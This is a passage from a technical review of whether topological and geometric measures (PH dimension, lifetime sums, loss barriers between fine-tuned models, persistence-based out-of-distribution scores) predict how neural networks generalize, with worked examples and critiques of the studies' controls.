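Birdal and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. They record the weights at many training steps, draw random samples of increasing size from these points, compute E_α for each sample and fit the line. Suppose α = 1, 300 points give a tree of length 5, and 4,800 points give a tree of length 40. The number of points grows 16-fold and the length 8-fold, so the slope is m = log 8 / log 16 = 0.75, and the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. When the slope is close to 1, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. A slope of 0.80 would give a dimension of 5, and 0.90 a dimension of 10.

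Doubling every distance doubles the length of every tree but doesn't change the slope. The PH dimension therefore avoids the main weakness of total persistence, which measures size as much as shape. The dimension can still be confounded, because the learning rate can also change how the steps are arranged relative to one another.

### One bound in full

The theorem by Andreeva and colleagues covers the stretch of training after the network has come close to a minimum of the loss. For any α between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − ζ, every step i of that stretch satisfies

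gap(wᵢ) ≤ 2B √(2 log(1 + K·E_α) / n) + 2B/√n + 3B √((I + log(1/ζ)) / (2n))

with K = 2(2L√n / B)^α. The symbols have the following meanings:

- gap(wᵢ) is the average loss on the whole data distribution minus the average loss on the training examples, for the weights at step i.
- B is the largest possible loss. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, then B = 1 and the gap is a difference between error rates.
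- n is the number of training examples, and ζ is the chance we accept that the bound fails.
- L converts distances into losses. Two sets of weights at distance r may differ by at most L·r in loss, averaged over the training examples. With the loss-based distance, L is 1.
- E_α is the lifetime sum of the path.
- I is the total mutual information between the path and the training data. Take any joint event, such as "the training set contains this image and the path passes through this region". Divide its actual probability by the probability it would have if the path came from a separate, independent training set. I is the logarithm of the largest such ratio, and it is zero if the path doesn't depend on the data at all.

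Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, B, L and α are 1, ζ is 0.05 and the tree has length 5. The first term is 0.037 and the second is 0.009. If the mutual information I were zero, the third would be 0.016, and the gap could be at most about 6 percentage points. A tree ten times as long would raise this bound by only half a point, because the lifetime sum is inside a logarithm. Because the mutual information is outside the logarithm, a value of about 11,100, or 0.22 per training example, is enough to make the third term alone exceed 100 percentage points.

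Nobody knows how large I is in practice. According to Leroux and colleagues, no usable limit on it exists for SGD or Adam (a popular variant of SGD that rescales each step) on deep networks. I also has to account for memorization. Suppose a network has memorized every training image, guesses on all others, and its weights have stopped changing. Its path is a single point, so E_α is zero and the first term vanishes. The gap is still large, so the theorem holds only because I is large.

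The theorem doesn't imply that lifetime sums correlate with the gap. It allows a short tree with a large gap if I is large, and because it gives only an upper bound on the gap, it also allows a long tree with a small gap. Finding no correlation wouldn't refute the theorem, and any correlation would be an empirical result that the theorem only suggests.

### Replacing the mutual information

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) replaces I with a measure of how much the path changes when the training data change. Suppose we choose a point on the path, then replace J training examples and train again. The algorithm is stable with parameter β if the new path contains a point whose loss on any given example differs from the chosen point's by at most β·J, averaged over the randomness of training. This must hold for every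 J and every way of choosing the point. If the network memorizes its data, β will usually be large, because replacing an example changes the network's answer on that example.

Under this condition, and with a Lipschitz condition that now has to hold only along each path, the average worst gap is at most

β^(1/3) · (2 + 2B + 2B · average of √(2 log(1 + K·E_α)))

The stability parameter β multiplies the lifetime sum instead of being added to it. If β shrinks as 1/n, where n is the amount of training data, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3). Halving it then takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times at the more usual rate of n^(−1/2). The stability bound also holds only on average over training sets, whereas the bound with mutual information holds with high probability for a single training set. The stability bound requires Euclidean distance, so it doesn't cover the loss-based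 version.

Tuci and colleagues estimated β by replacing 50 training examples, retraining and comparing losses on 500 held-out examples. They acknowledge that this somewhat underestimates β, which is defined over all possible examples. They tested a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and GraphSAGE (a network for graph data), each with two learning rates and two batch sizes. The actual worst gaps were between 4.6 and 12.8 percentage points. The estimated bounds were between 48 and 105 points, about 8 to 15 times as large. Six of the eight bounds were below 100 points, the largest possible gap, and so ruled out some gaps.

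These figures provide no evidence about topology, however, because Tuci and colleagues calculated them with a simpler bound that depends on β and the number of training steps but not on the lifetime sum. They used this bound to avoid estimating Lipschitz constants. The differences between the eight bounds come from the stability estimate.

### Controlling for the learning rate

Birdal et al. and Dupuis et al. both reported that networks with a higher PH dimension have larger gaps. Tan, García-Redondo et al. (2024) checked this in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, using the most thorough controls in this literature. They repeated the main experiment of Dupuis et al., in which the networks differ only in learning rate and batch size, with six values of each (36 combinations). After each network converged, they trained it for another 5,000 steps and computed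 the PH dimension of those steps, once with Euclidean distance and once with the loss-based distance.

They trained fully connected networks with five and seven layers to predict California house prices or recognize MNIST digits, with ten random seeds per combination. They also trained AlexNet, an older and larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with one seed. For comparison, they computed two quantities that don't involve topology: the norm of the final weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The table shows how closely each quantity's ranking of the networks matches their ranking by gap, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

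| Network and data | Euclidean PH dimension | Loss-based PH dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

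Most of the PH dimension results look good on their own, but the weight norm is more strongly correlated with the gap in every row, and so is the ratio of the two training settings in all three classification problems. One could therefore rank those classifiers by that ratio without examining the networks. The weight norm can't simply replace PH dimension, because its correlation with the gap is positive for house prices and negative for images, and one would have to know the sign in advance.

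The −0.31 for AlexNet contradicts the earlier result by Dupuis and colleagues. It comes from several networks that had high learning rates and very high loss-based dimensions but small gaps. Tan and colleagues couldn't find out why such networks appeared in their runs and not in the earlier ones. One possible explanation is that the loss-based estimate for AlexNet is too unstable to predict anything. Tan and colleagues computed the dimension from three successive windows of 5,000 steps and ranked the same networks by each. For AlexNet, the Euclidean rankings agreed well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, but the loss-based rankings from the first and third windows had a correlation of only 0.14.

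Next, they calculated partial correlations. At a fixed batch size, they used the learning rate to predict both the PH dimension and the gap, subtracted the predictions and correlated the remainders. If the learning rate explains the whole relationship, these remainders should be uncorrelated. Four combinations of network and data (they left out AlexNet) and six batch sizes give 24 correlations for each kind of distance.

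For the Euclidean dimension, 16 of the 24 rank correlations were no longer statistically significant. The loss-based dimension seems to do better, since only seven of its correlations were not significant, and Tan and colleagues suggest it may be the more suitable measure. However, seven of its 17 significant correlations were negative, all for house prices, and the strongest was −0.82. For the five-layer network on house prices, the loss-based dimension had an overall correlation of 0.78 with the gap, but the correlation was −0.65 at a batch size of 200 after accounting for the learning rate. So among comparable networks, a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests. The best evidence for the PH dimension comes from the seven-layer network on MNIST, where the loss-based correlation was positive at every batch size, although it fell from 0.82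 at the smallest to 0.30 at the largest.

Partial correlations can miss relationships that don't follow a simple trend, so Tan and colleagues also tested for conditional independence. They measured how much information the PH dimension provides about the gap once the learning rate is known. Then they shuffled the values among networks trained with the same settings, which removes any real link but preserves the influence of the settings, and compared the original result with the shuffled ones. On MNIST, the original result didn't stand out in 20 of 24 tests. These tests could have missed a weak link, since each setting had only ten seeds and the gap on MNIST may hardly vary between seeds.

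For house prices, most of the tests found a dependence, which Tan and colleagues treat as a sign that a causal relationship may exist. But the test doesn't distinguish between positive and negative relationships, and ten of the 12 significant partial correlations for house prices were negative. A negative relationship doesn't support using a high PH dimension as a warning of a large gap.

Birdal and colleagues also tried changing the dimension directly. They added a penalty to the loss that pushes training toward paths of lower PH dimension, and they report better test accuracy and smaller generalization gaps, especially at learning rates and batch sizes that normally give poor results. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the penalty may also change how far the weights move, so the improvement doesn't establish that the lower dimension caused it.

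### Bad starting points and wider networks

All the networks in the grid start from ordinary random weights. Tan and colleagues also used adversarial initialization, a method that deliberately produces networks that generalize poorly. They trained a network on images with random labels until it had memorized them, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the correct labels. The network still fits the correct training data, but it has a larger gap than one with a normal start. All networks in this experiment had the same learning rate and batch size, so neither could confound the results.

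The PH dimension should have been higher for the networks with the bad start, which had the larger gap. With both distances, it was higher for AlexNet but lower for the five-layer network on MNIST and a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In those two cases, someone who chose the network with the lower PH dimension would have picked the worse one. AlexNet and the five-layer convolutional network were both trained on CIFAR-10, so the data alone can't explain why the measure worked for one and failed for the other. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that explains it.

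They then varied the width of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. As such networks get wider, their test accuracy can rise, fall and then rise again, a pattern called double descent. Over the critical range of widths, the generalization gap moved steadily in one direction, but the Euclidean PH dimension showed double descent, so it tracked test accuracy rather than the gap. The loss-based dimension was unstable and tracked neither. This experiment is less conclusive than the others because it used only three seeds and because the method normally requires networks to fit their training data completely, which some of the narrower ones never did.

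Tan and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the theory and the experiments disagree. Real training may violate the technical assumptions of the theorems, and it isn't clear which designs and settings satisfy them. Alternatively, the mutual information may be so large that the dimension hardly affects the bound. The second explanation fits the results from adversarial starts well. If the weights still carry traces of memorized images, the problem may be how the path depends on the data, which a measure of the path's shape alone might not detect. But nobody has measured the mutual information in these networks, so this is still a guess.

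### What later experiments add

Andreeva and colleagues tested lifetime sums on newer designs, including three kinds of vision transformer and two kinds of graph network, again with six learning rates and six batch sizes. They computed correlations separately for learning rate and batch size, each time comparing only networks that differed in that setting alone, and then averaged the two results. The table shows these averages for two of the transformers and both graph networks, using the loss-based distance.

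| Network and data | PH dimension | Lifetime sum E₁ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 |

For these two transformers, the PH dimension correlated positively with the gap when only the learning rate changed (0.93 and 0.69), but in the wrong direction when only the batch size changed (−0.67 and −0.47). The loss-based lifetime sum correlated positively with the gap in both cases. This answers part of the criticism by Tan and colleagues, because a correlation that holds when only one setting varies can't come from changes in the setting held fixed, though it can still come from the one that varies. Andreeva and colleagues compared lifetime sums with PH dimensions and with magnitude, a measure of the effective number of distinct points in a set, but their main results don't include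 the weight norm or the learning rate itself.

Lifetime sums need such a comparison even more than the PH dimension does. E₁ is the length of the shortest tree that connects all the points on the training path. The path is one such tree, so E₁ cannot exceed the path's length. Under plain SGD, the Euclidean length of each step is the learning rate times the size of the gradient (the vector of slopes of the loss), so E₁ is at most the learning rate times the sum of the gradient sizes. If E₁ is usually close to this limit, adding up the step lengths would predict the gap just as well, without persistent homology.

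An experiment with image generators suggests that this may happen. In *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025) trained networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. They varied the learning rate and batch size and measured the gap between the denoising loss on test and training images. Lifetime sums correlated very well with this gap on photographs of butterflies and flowers. Results on MNIST were more mixed, possibly because those networks had not fully converged. The experiment extends the correlation to a quite different type of network. But the average squared size of the gradients, multiplied by the batch size, also correlated very well with the gap on the photographs, and Dupuis and colleagues remark that it behaves very similarly to the lifetime sum E₁.

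The least favorable results for topology come from the same research group. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) examines training with large learning rates, where the weights keep bouncing around without settling. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature a, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. If a exceeds 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time. In real networks, the largest curvature often hovers around this threshold while the loss continues to fall.

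They propose a measure called the sharpness dimension, which uses the curvature of the loss in all directions instead of a barcode. For each direction, they take the logarithm of the factor by which a training step stretches or shrinks small differences, then sort these logarithms from largest to smallest. If the logarithms are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5, the running totals are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. The total stays positive for three directions, which count as 3. The fourth direction adds the last positive total divided by the size of the fourth logarithm, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the dimension is 3.4.

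On a three-layer network with 12,960 weights, trained on MNIST with five learning rates and five batch sizes, the sharpness dimension predicted the gap best. Both versions of the PH dimension failed to predict it, and lifetime sums were only weakly correlated with it. On a larger network with 278,800 weights, a PH dimension computed from the last 5,000 training steps did slightly better than the sharpness dimension when one setting varied at a time, but the sharpness dimension did better over the full grid. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, PH dimensions and lifetime sums were informative in some settings, but less consistently than the sharpness dimension. These comparisons favor the sharpness dimension and were run by the people who invented it, but several of them had also developed the topological measures.

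Together, these experiments strengthen the case for lifetime sums and weaken the case for the PH dimension. They mostly vary training settings and don't repeat the test with adversarial starts, the only one in which the settings were fixed and the networks still differed in quality. Removing the mutual information from the theorem makes the bound possible to estimate, but only an experiment can show whether the shape of a path can reveal that a network began by memorizing.

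### All of these theorems assume a single distribution

From Şimşekli and colleagues onwards, every theorem in this line assumes that the training examples are independent draws from some distribution, and that the loss on new data is an average over the same distribution. For a network that has to work on data from elsewhere, the difference between its new loss and its training loss has two parts:

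new loss − training loss = (new loss − loss on the training distribution) + (loss on the training distribution − training loss)

The theorems bound only the second part, the gap, and don't account for the effect of the shift. The CoinRun agent that runs to the right can have a gap of zero, and no bound on that gap can limit how many coins it misses once the coin moves. A better estimate of the mutual information or a tighter measure of the path would not change this.

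Another limitation of the loss-based distance is that it is zero between any two sets of weights with the same loss on every training example, even if they produce different answers on every other input. If one network has learned the intended rule, another has learned a rule that matches it only in training, and both are perfect on the training data, the distance between them is zero. Replacing one with the other anywhere on a path therefore doesn't change the barcode or any lifetime sum or PH dimension computed from it. Euclidean distance does distinguish the two networks, but the theorems relate that distance only to losses on the training distribution, where the two rules agree.

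## Does the loss landscape show which rule a network learned?

Training losses alone can't distinguish two networks that fit every training example but follow different rules. The networks between them in weight space may be more informative. If we average the weights of two good networks and the result performs badly, the two may solve the task in different ways. In 2022, two research groups used this idea to separate models by the rule they follow. This is the closest that work on loss landscapes has come to predicting how a model generalizes, not just how well. But the method depends on straight lines between networks, which a barcode doesn't record.

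### Valleys, passes and straight lines

The loss landscape is the loss plotted as a height above each possible set of weights. At loss level t, two sets of weights belong to the same H0 component if the loss never exceeds t along some path between them. When two components merge at a pass as t rises, the bar for the component with the higher minimum loss ends.

*Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology* (Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues, 2019) describes where a valley's bar ends. Each path from the bottom of the valley to any point with a lower loss has a highest loss along it, and the bar ends at the smallest of these highest losses. If two valleys have bottoms at 0.1 and 0.2 and the lowest pass between them is at 0.5, there is one finite bar, from 0.2 to 0.5.

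Nobody can check every path in a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers often check only the straight line. For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and loss L, the barrier is

barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)) ]

The barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend of their weights exceeds the corresponding weighted average of their own losses. Two networks are linearly connected if there is almost no barrier between them. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line between two networks are 0.40, 0.30, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40. The average is 0.40 everywhere, so the barrier is 0.10. That understates the hump in the middle, which rises 0.20 above the dips on either side. The convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line, is 0.20.

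### Clusters of fine-tuned language models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied copies of BERT, a language model from Google, after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They used three tasks:

- MNLI: decide whether one sentence follows from another (100 copies, which McCoy and colleagues had trained for an earlier study).
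- QQP: decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same (100 copies).
- CoLA: decide whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable (48 copies).

All copies started from the same pretrained weights. Within each task, they differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the final layer.

Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at intervals of one tenth along the straight line between each pair of copies, using 512 examples like the training data, and computed the convexity gap. They then used spectral clustering to group the copies so that gaps were small within clusters and large between them. On MNLI, 12 of the 100 copies formed a separate cluster.

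To find out which rules the copies followed, the researchers used diagnostic datasets on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that only checks for shared words will accept it. The researchers tested the MNLI copies on pairs like this from a dataset called HANS, the QQP copies on question pairs with rearranged words, and the CoLA copies on sentences from linguistics papers that weren't used in the training data.

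| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar data (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, word-overlap pairs (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, familiar data (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, rearranged questions (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, familiar data (MCC) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new linguistics papers (MCC) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

(F1 and MCC are scores that equal 1 for perfect answers. The smaller CoLA cluster is a single copy.)

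The word-overlap result is the most striking, although the correct answer to all these pairs is "no" and random guessing would score 50%, so even the networks in the larger cluster usually follow the shortcut.

The best evidence for a difference in rules comes from another part of HANS, which tests whether a model labels any complete clause of the first sentence as following from it. Such a model would label "The dog slept" as following from "If the dog slept, the cat ate." Copies that did well on these pairs tended to be in the smaller cluster, which did worse on the word-overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues infer that the smaller cluster treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while the larger one uses grammatical structure, sometimes incorrectly.

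Clusters might also give an early warning of how a network will generalize. At three stages of fine-tuning on QQP, copies near the boundary between the clusters tended to drift toward the larger one, while copies near the center of either cluster became more firmly part of it. For MNLI, convexity gaps computed on training data alone also predicted accuracy on word-overlap pairs.

### Simpler explanations

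The clusters also differ in accuracy on familiar data. On MNLI, their average accuracies differ by 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster on familiar data and by 1.9 on word-overlap pairs. On QQP, the differences are 7.0 on familiar data and 2.4 on the rearranged questions. The smaller clusters may therefore just contain worse models.

Juneja and colleagues reply that all 12 copies in the smaller MNLI cluster fall at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on word overlap, but only 1.0 on familiar data. They also point to the clause test, where the order is reversed. The second reply is more convincing, but it doesn't completely separate the rule a copy learned from the copy's overall quality. A copy that has learned more grammar probably also does better on familiar sentences, so ordinary validation accuracy may contain some of the same information.

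The distance between two sets of weights is an even simpler alternative, because it requires no loss measurements. It produced very clear clusters and predicted the diagnostic results. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that this distance might matter most. But they ruled out sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around a network, which predicted word-overlap accuracy much less well than the clusters did.

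The clusters also depend on the model and the training method. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. It did better on word-overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters, although its barriers were about as large as BERT's. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's final layer first and the rest afterwards, the clusters mostly disappeared.

This method needs a population of models to compare, so it doesn't work for someone with a single trained model. Measuring the gaps for 100 models took 114 hours of GPU time, on top of about 500 hours to train the 100 QQP copies. The clusters also come without labels, so someone has to test at least a few members on out-of-distribution examples to learn which rule each cluster follows. Choosing the larger cluster would have worked for MNLI and QQP but not for CoLA, where the outlier generalized best. If every training run learns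 the same wrong rule, as the CoinRun agents may do, there could be just one cluster, with no warning that the rule is wrong.

### Image classifiers with a planted shortcut

The second study independently supports this, using a different kind of model and more control over the rules. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, with its position indicating the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the plain images ignored it. The researchers checked this by moving the box at random or by replacing the photograph while leaving the box in place.

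Loss barriers remained on the straight lines between the two kinds of network, even after a search for a better matching of their neurons. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks after accounting for the symmetries of the architecture, the networks must rely on different features. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

They also took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. With small or medium learning rates, the new network usually stayed linearly connected to the old one and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks and the reliance disappeared. Because the learning rate could affect both the barrier and the reliance, they tried creating a barrier deliberately. Their method rewards high loss on the line between the old and new networks,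 and similar average activations for images with and without the box.

In one test, 60% of the original training images contained the box. When the box was in a random position, the network was 23.6% accurate after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate and 73.4% accurate after fine-tuning with the new method. When the box matched the label but the photograph did not, the network still gave the box's label 83.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 8.75% after the new method, about what guessing would give. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100 with the shortcut in 90% of the original images, where the network still gave the shortcut's label for 46.0% of images with the wrong photograph.

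This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the barrier can't account for the whole effect. The reward for similar activations directly discourages reliance on the box, and Lubana and colleagues found that both parts of the method were important. Their networks also learned different rules because they were trained on different data. In the BERT experiments, the networks were trained on the same data, which is closer to the problem of predicting an unintended goal.

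### Barriers that come from the order of neurons

A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges. Swapping them along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. If we average the original weights with the swapped ones, both neurons respond equally to both kinds of edge, and the network can no longer tell horizontal edges from vertical ones.

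Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that such permutations explain the barriers between independently trained networks. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first demonstration with a simple matching algorithm needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual or a particular kind of normalization, and later work extended the result to other network designs.

Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, have further symmetries. For example, the internal coordinates of the whole network can be rotated and the weights adjusted so that the output stays the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) used these symmetries to align independently trained networks. The barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.00 between small image transformers on CIFAR-10, and from 4.35 to 0.41 between small GPT-2 models. Restricting the coordinate changes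 to permutations left a barrier of 1.58 for GPT-2.

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) reduced the loss barrier between two billion-weight language models from 4.60 to 0.23. Matching the weights by similarity alone didn't help, so they also adjusted the alignment to lower the loss of the blended models. A barrier that remains after one search for an alignment may therefore disappear after a better search, although a much higher barrier remained between two larger OLMo models.

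The BERT copies should have less of this problem because they share their pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues matched neurons between copies within each attention head (a part of a transformer layer) and found that they already corresponded without reordering. That makes permutations an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out the other symmetries. The newer alignment studies don't rule them out either, because they measure how well blends do on standard test data, not whether the original networks follow different rules.

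The absence of a loss barrier between two models also doesn't show that they behave the same way. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares two fine-tuned models that differ only in their random seed. Accuracy drops by at most 0.7 percentage points along the straight line between their weights, yet the models disagree on 8.3% of decisions.

### Curved paths around the barrier

Two networks can be in the same component even if no symmetry removes the barrier between them, because a curved path may go around it. Juneja and colleagues easily found such paths between BERT copies that rely on word overlap and copies that rely on it less. The loss on familiar data stayed almost constant along the curve, while the loss on word-overlap pairs rose and fell. Lubana and colleagues found quadratic curves between networks that use the box and networks that ignore it. They also state that if a network has enough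 weights, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, whatever features they rely on.

(Not all evidence for curved paths is equally good. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) shows that a popular program for finding them produces two closely related networks if the user runs it twice with the default seed. That doesn't explain the paths found here, since these networks behave differently.)

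This is a serious problem for topological summaries. At a loss level slightly above that of the trained networks, both kinds of network are in the same component, so H0 can't separate them. A barcode of the landscape stays the same if we bend weight space without tearing it, but bending turns straight lines into curves, so the successful measure is geometric, not topological. Barannikov and colleagues suggest that if a low-loss path joins two minima, their predictions are "somehow equivalent". The BERT and box experiments are counterexamples, at least for predictions on unfamiliar data.

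One could still compute a barcode by treating each trained model as a point and the convexity gap between two models as their distance. Two well-separated clusters would then produce one long H0 bar. But the useful information would come from the gaps, and the barcode would only be another way to cluster the models.

### Barcodes and merge trees of the landscape

Other researchers compute barcodes of the loss landscape, mostly to explain how easily a network trains or how well it generalizes. Barannikov and colleagues sampled random sets of weights, linked nearby ones and tracked the connected components as the loss level rose. Their networks had at most three hidden layers of two or three neurons and learned a wavy function of one variable. The bars reached up to a loss of about 0.55 to 0.65 in networks with one hidden layer of two neurons, but only 0.1 to 0.3 in networks with three such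 layers.

They interpret this as good for training, because low bars mean that a network can escape poor minima with only a small increase in loss. But deeper networks can also fit the function better, which lowers the minima themselves, so the position of the bars partly reflects how low a loss the network can reach. They also write that among minima with the same loss, those with lower bars have smaller errors on new data, but they give no figures for this.

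A merge tree represents each valley as a branch and each pass as the point where branches join. It contains the H0 barcode and also records which valleys merge. *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) computes both the merge tree and the barcode, but acknowledges that its landscapes have far fewer dimensions than the billions in modern networks. *Landscaper* (2026) treats many short bars as a sign of noise that can promote overfitting, and a long bar as a deep valley that can trap training.

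Landscapes with few dimensions tend to exaggerate such traps. Every path within a slice of the landscape also exists in the full space, which contains many more paths, so the lowest pass between two points is never higher in the full space than in the slice. A straight line is the most extreme slice because it has only one dimension. *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) repeatedly jumps away from a trained network's weights and retrains, to try to avoid the limits of lines and planes. It reports that these samples contain more information about generalization. This information concerns how well a network performs and doesn't identify the rule it learned.

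### The result with 50 ResNet-18 networks

*Categorical Invariants of Learning Dynamics* reports the highest correlation for landscape barcodes, an R² of 0.82. Besides the confounders, the measurement itself has problems. The paper counts a total persistence above 50 as high and one below 20 as low, but for any persistence above 3.5, its fitted line predicts that a network will be more accurate on new data than on its training data. At 50, the predicted difference is 158 percentage points, which is impossible.

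The program printed in the paper doesn't measure the loss landscape either. It adds random noise to the trained weights many times and computes the loss each time, but never uses the losses. It passes only the noise to the persistent homology routine, so the barcode describes a cloud of random points and would be almost the same for every ResNet-18, however well it generalizes.

The reported values don't fit this calculation. The paper's samples are 5,000 points in a ball of radius 1 around the trained weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and in that many dimensions, nearly all pairs of random points in such a ball are about 1.4 apart. The H0 bars alone would add up to about 7,000, not 20 or 50.

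The list of training settings allows 72 combinations, and the paper doesn't say which of them the 50 networks used. It also reports that persistence rises with batch size, so batch size alone could account for some of the correlation. Without the data or a program that could have produced these numbers, the R² of 0.82 should not count as evidence that landscape topology predicts generalization.

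## Can shape measures flag unfamiliar inputs or rank models under distribution shift?

In the BERT and box experiments, researchers could tell which rule a network had learned because they had test examples on which the candidate rules gave different answers. People who deploy a model rarely know beforehand what such examples will look like. They can instead flag inputs unlike the training data, so that someone can check how the model handles them, or measure several models on familiar data to predict which will do best after a shift. Persistent homology has had some success at flagging unfamiliar inputs, though mostly in comparison with weak baselines. The better results on ranking models come from other measures of shape. Neither flagging inputs nor ranking models shows whether a model has learned the wrong goal.

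### Batches of unfamiliar images

Naitzat and colleagues found that small, well-trained networks gather each class into a single clump. In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger network does the same with kinds of images that weren't in its training data. They trained one ResNet-18 on MNIST digits and another on CIFAR-10 photographs. The unfamiliar images came from EMNIST, which extends MNIST with handwritten letters, and from CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

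For each image, they recorded the 512 activations in the last layer before the output. They then drew 150 images at random from one dataset, computed the barcode of the 150 points and averaged the lengths of the finite H0 bars. They repeated this 50,000 times per dataset. The table shows the range that contains 95% of these averages.

| Network trained on | Training images | Test images | Unfamiliar images |
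|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00–1.12 | 1.00–1.11 | 1.30–1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45–1.59 | 1.53–1.72 | 2.27–2.46 |

Judging by the midpoints, the bars were about 30% longer for EMNIST and 56% longer for CIFAR-100 than for the training images. The ranges for familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, so a batch of 150 unfamiliar images would be easy to recognize. The longest H0 bar and the H1 bars were less useful because their ranges overlapped. On MNIST, the longest H0 bar was typically longer for the training images than for the unfamiliar ones.

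Recognizing a single unfamiliar image this way is much harder. Suppose a batch contains 149 CIFAR-10 test images and one unfamiliar image, which adds a bar of the average CIFAR-100 length. The mean bar length rises by about 0.005, while the range for batches of test images is 0.19 wide.

The CIFAR-100 result is also confounded by the number of classes. A batch of 150 CIFAR-10 images contains about 15 from each class, while a batch of 150 CIFAR-100 images contains about 78 different classes. Even if the network gathered each class into its own tight clump, about 77 of the 149 bars would have to connect different clumps, compared with nine for CIFAR-10. Part of the difference may come from the larger number of classes rather than from unfamiliarity. Batches from only ten CIFAR-100 classes would have been a simple control.

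The lengths of the H0 bars are the edge lengths of the shortest tree connecting the points, so their mean mostly reflects how far apart neighboring points lie. The average distance from each image to its nearest neighbor might work just as well. Datta and colleagues didn't compare their summary with that distance or with any standard detector.

### Scoring one input at a time

Standard detectors give each input its own score. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset for testing such detectors, describes three common scores:

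- The network's confidence in its top answer. Low confidence suggests an unfamiliar input.
- The Mahalanobis distance from the input's activations to the nearest class center. This distance takes into account how widely the activations normally vary in each direction.
- The distance to the nearest familiar examples in the same space.

*Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike and colleagues, 2021) proposed a topological score for single inputs. It resembles neural persistence, except that the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight times the activation of the neuron it starts from. The strongest connections again enter first, and each layer's barcode is a sorted list of the strengths of the connections that merged two components. The method averages these lists over all training inputs that the network assigns to the same class. To score a new input, it computes the root-mean-square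 difference in each layer between the input's list and the average list for its predicted class, then averages these differences over the layers.

For example, suppose neurons A and B feed into neurons C and D. A has activation 2 and weights of 0.5 to C and 0.2 to D, while B has activation 1 and weights of 0.6 to C and 0.1 to D. The connection strengths are 1.0 for A–C, 0.4 for A–D, 0.6 for B–C and 0.1 for B–D. The three strongest connections link all four neurons, so the list is 1.0, 0.6, 0.4. If the average list for the predicted class is 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, this layer's distance is 0.2.

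Lacombe and colleagues compared the score with the network's confidence. The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a random unfamiliar input looks more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50.

| Unfamiliar data | AUC, confidence | AUC, topological uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 58.3 | 94.7 |
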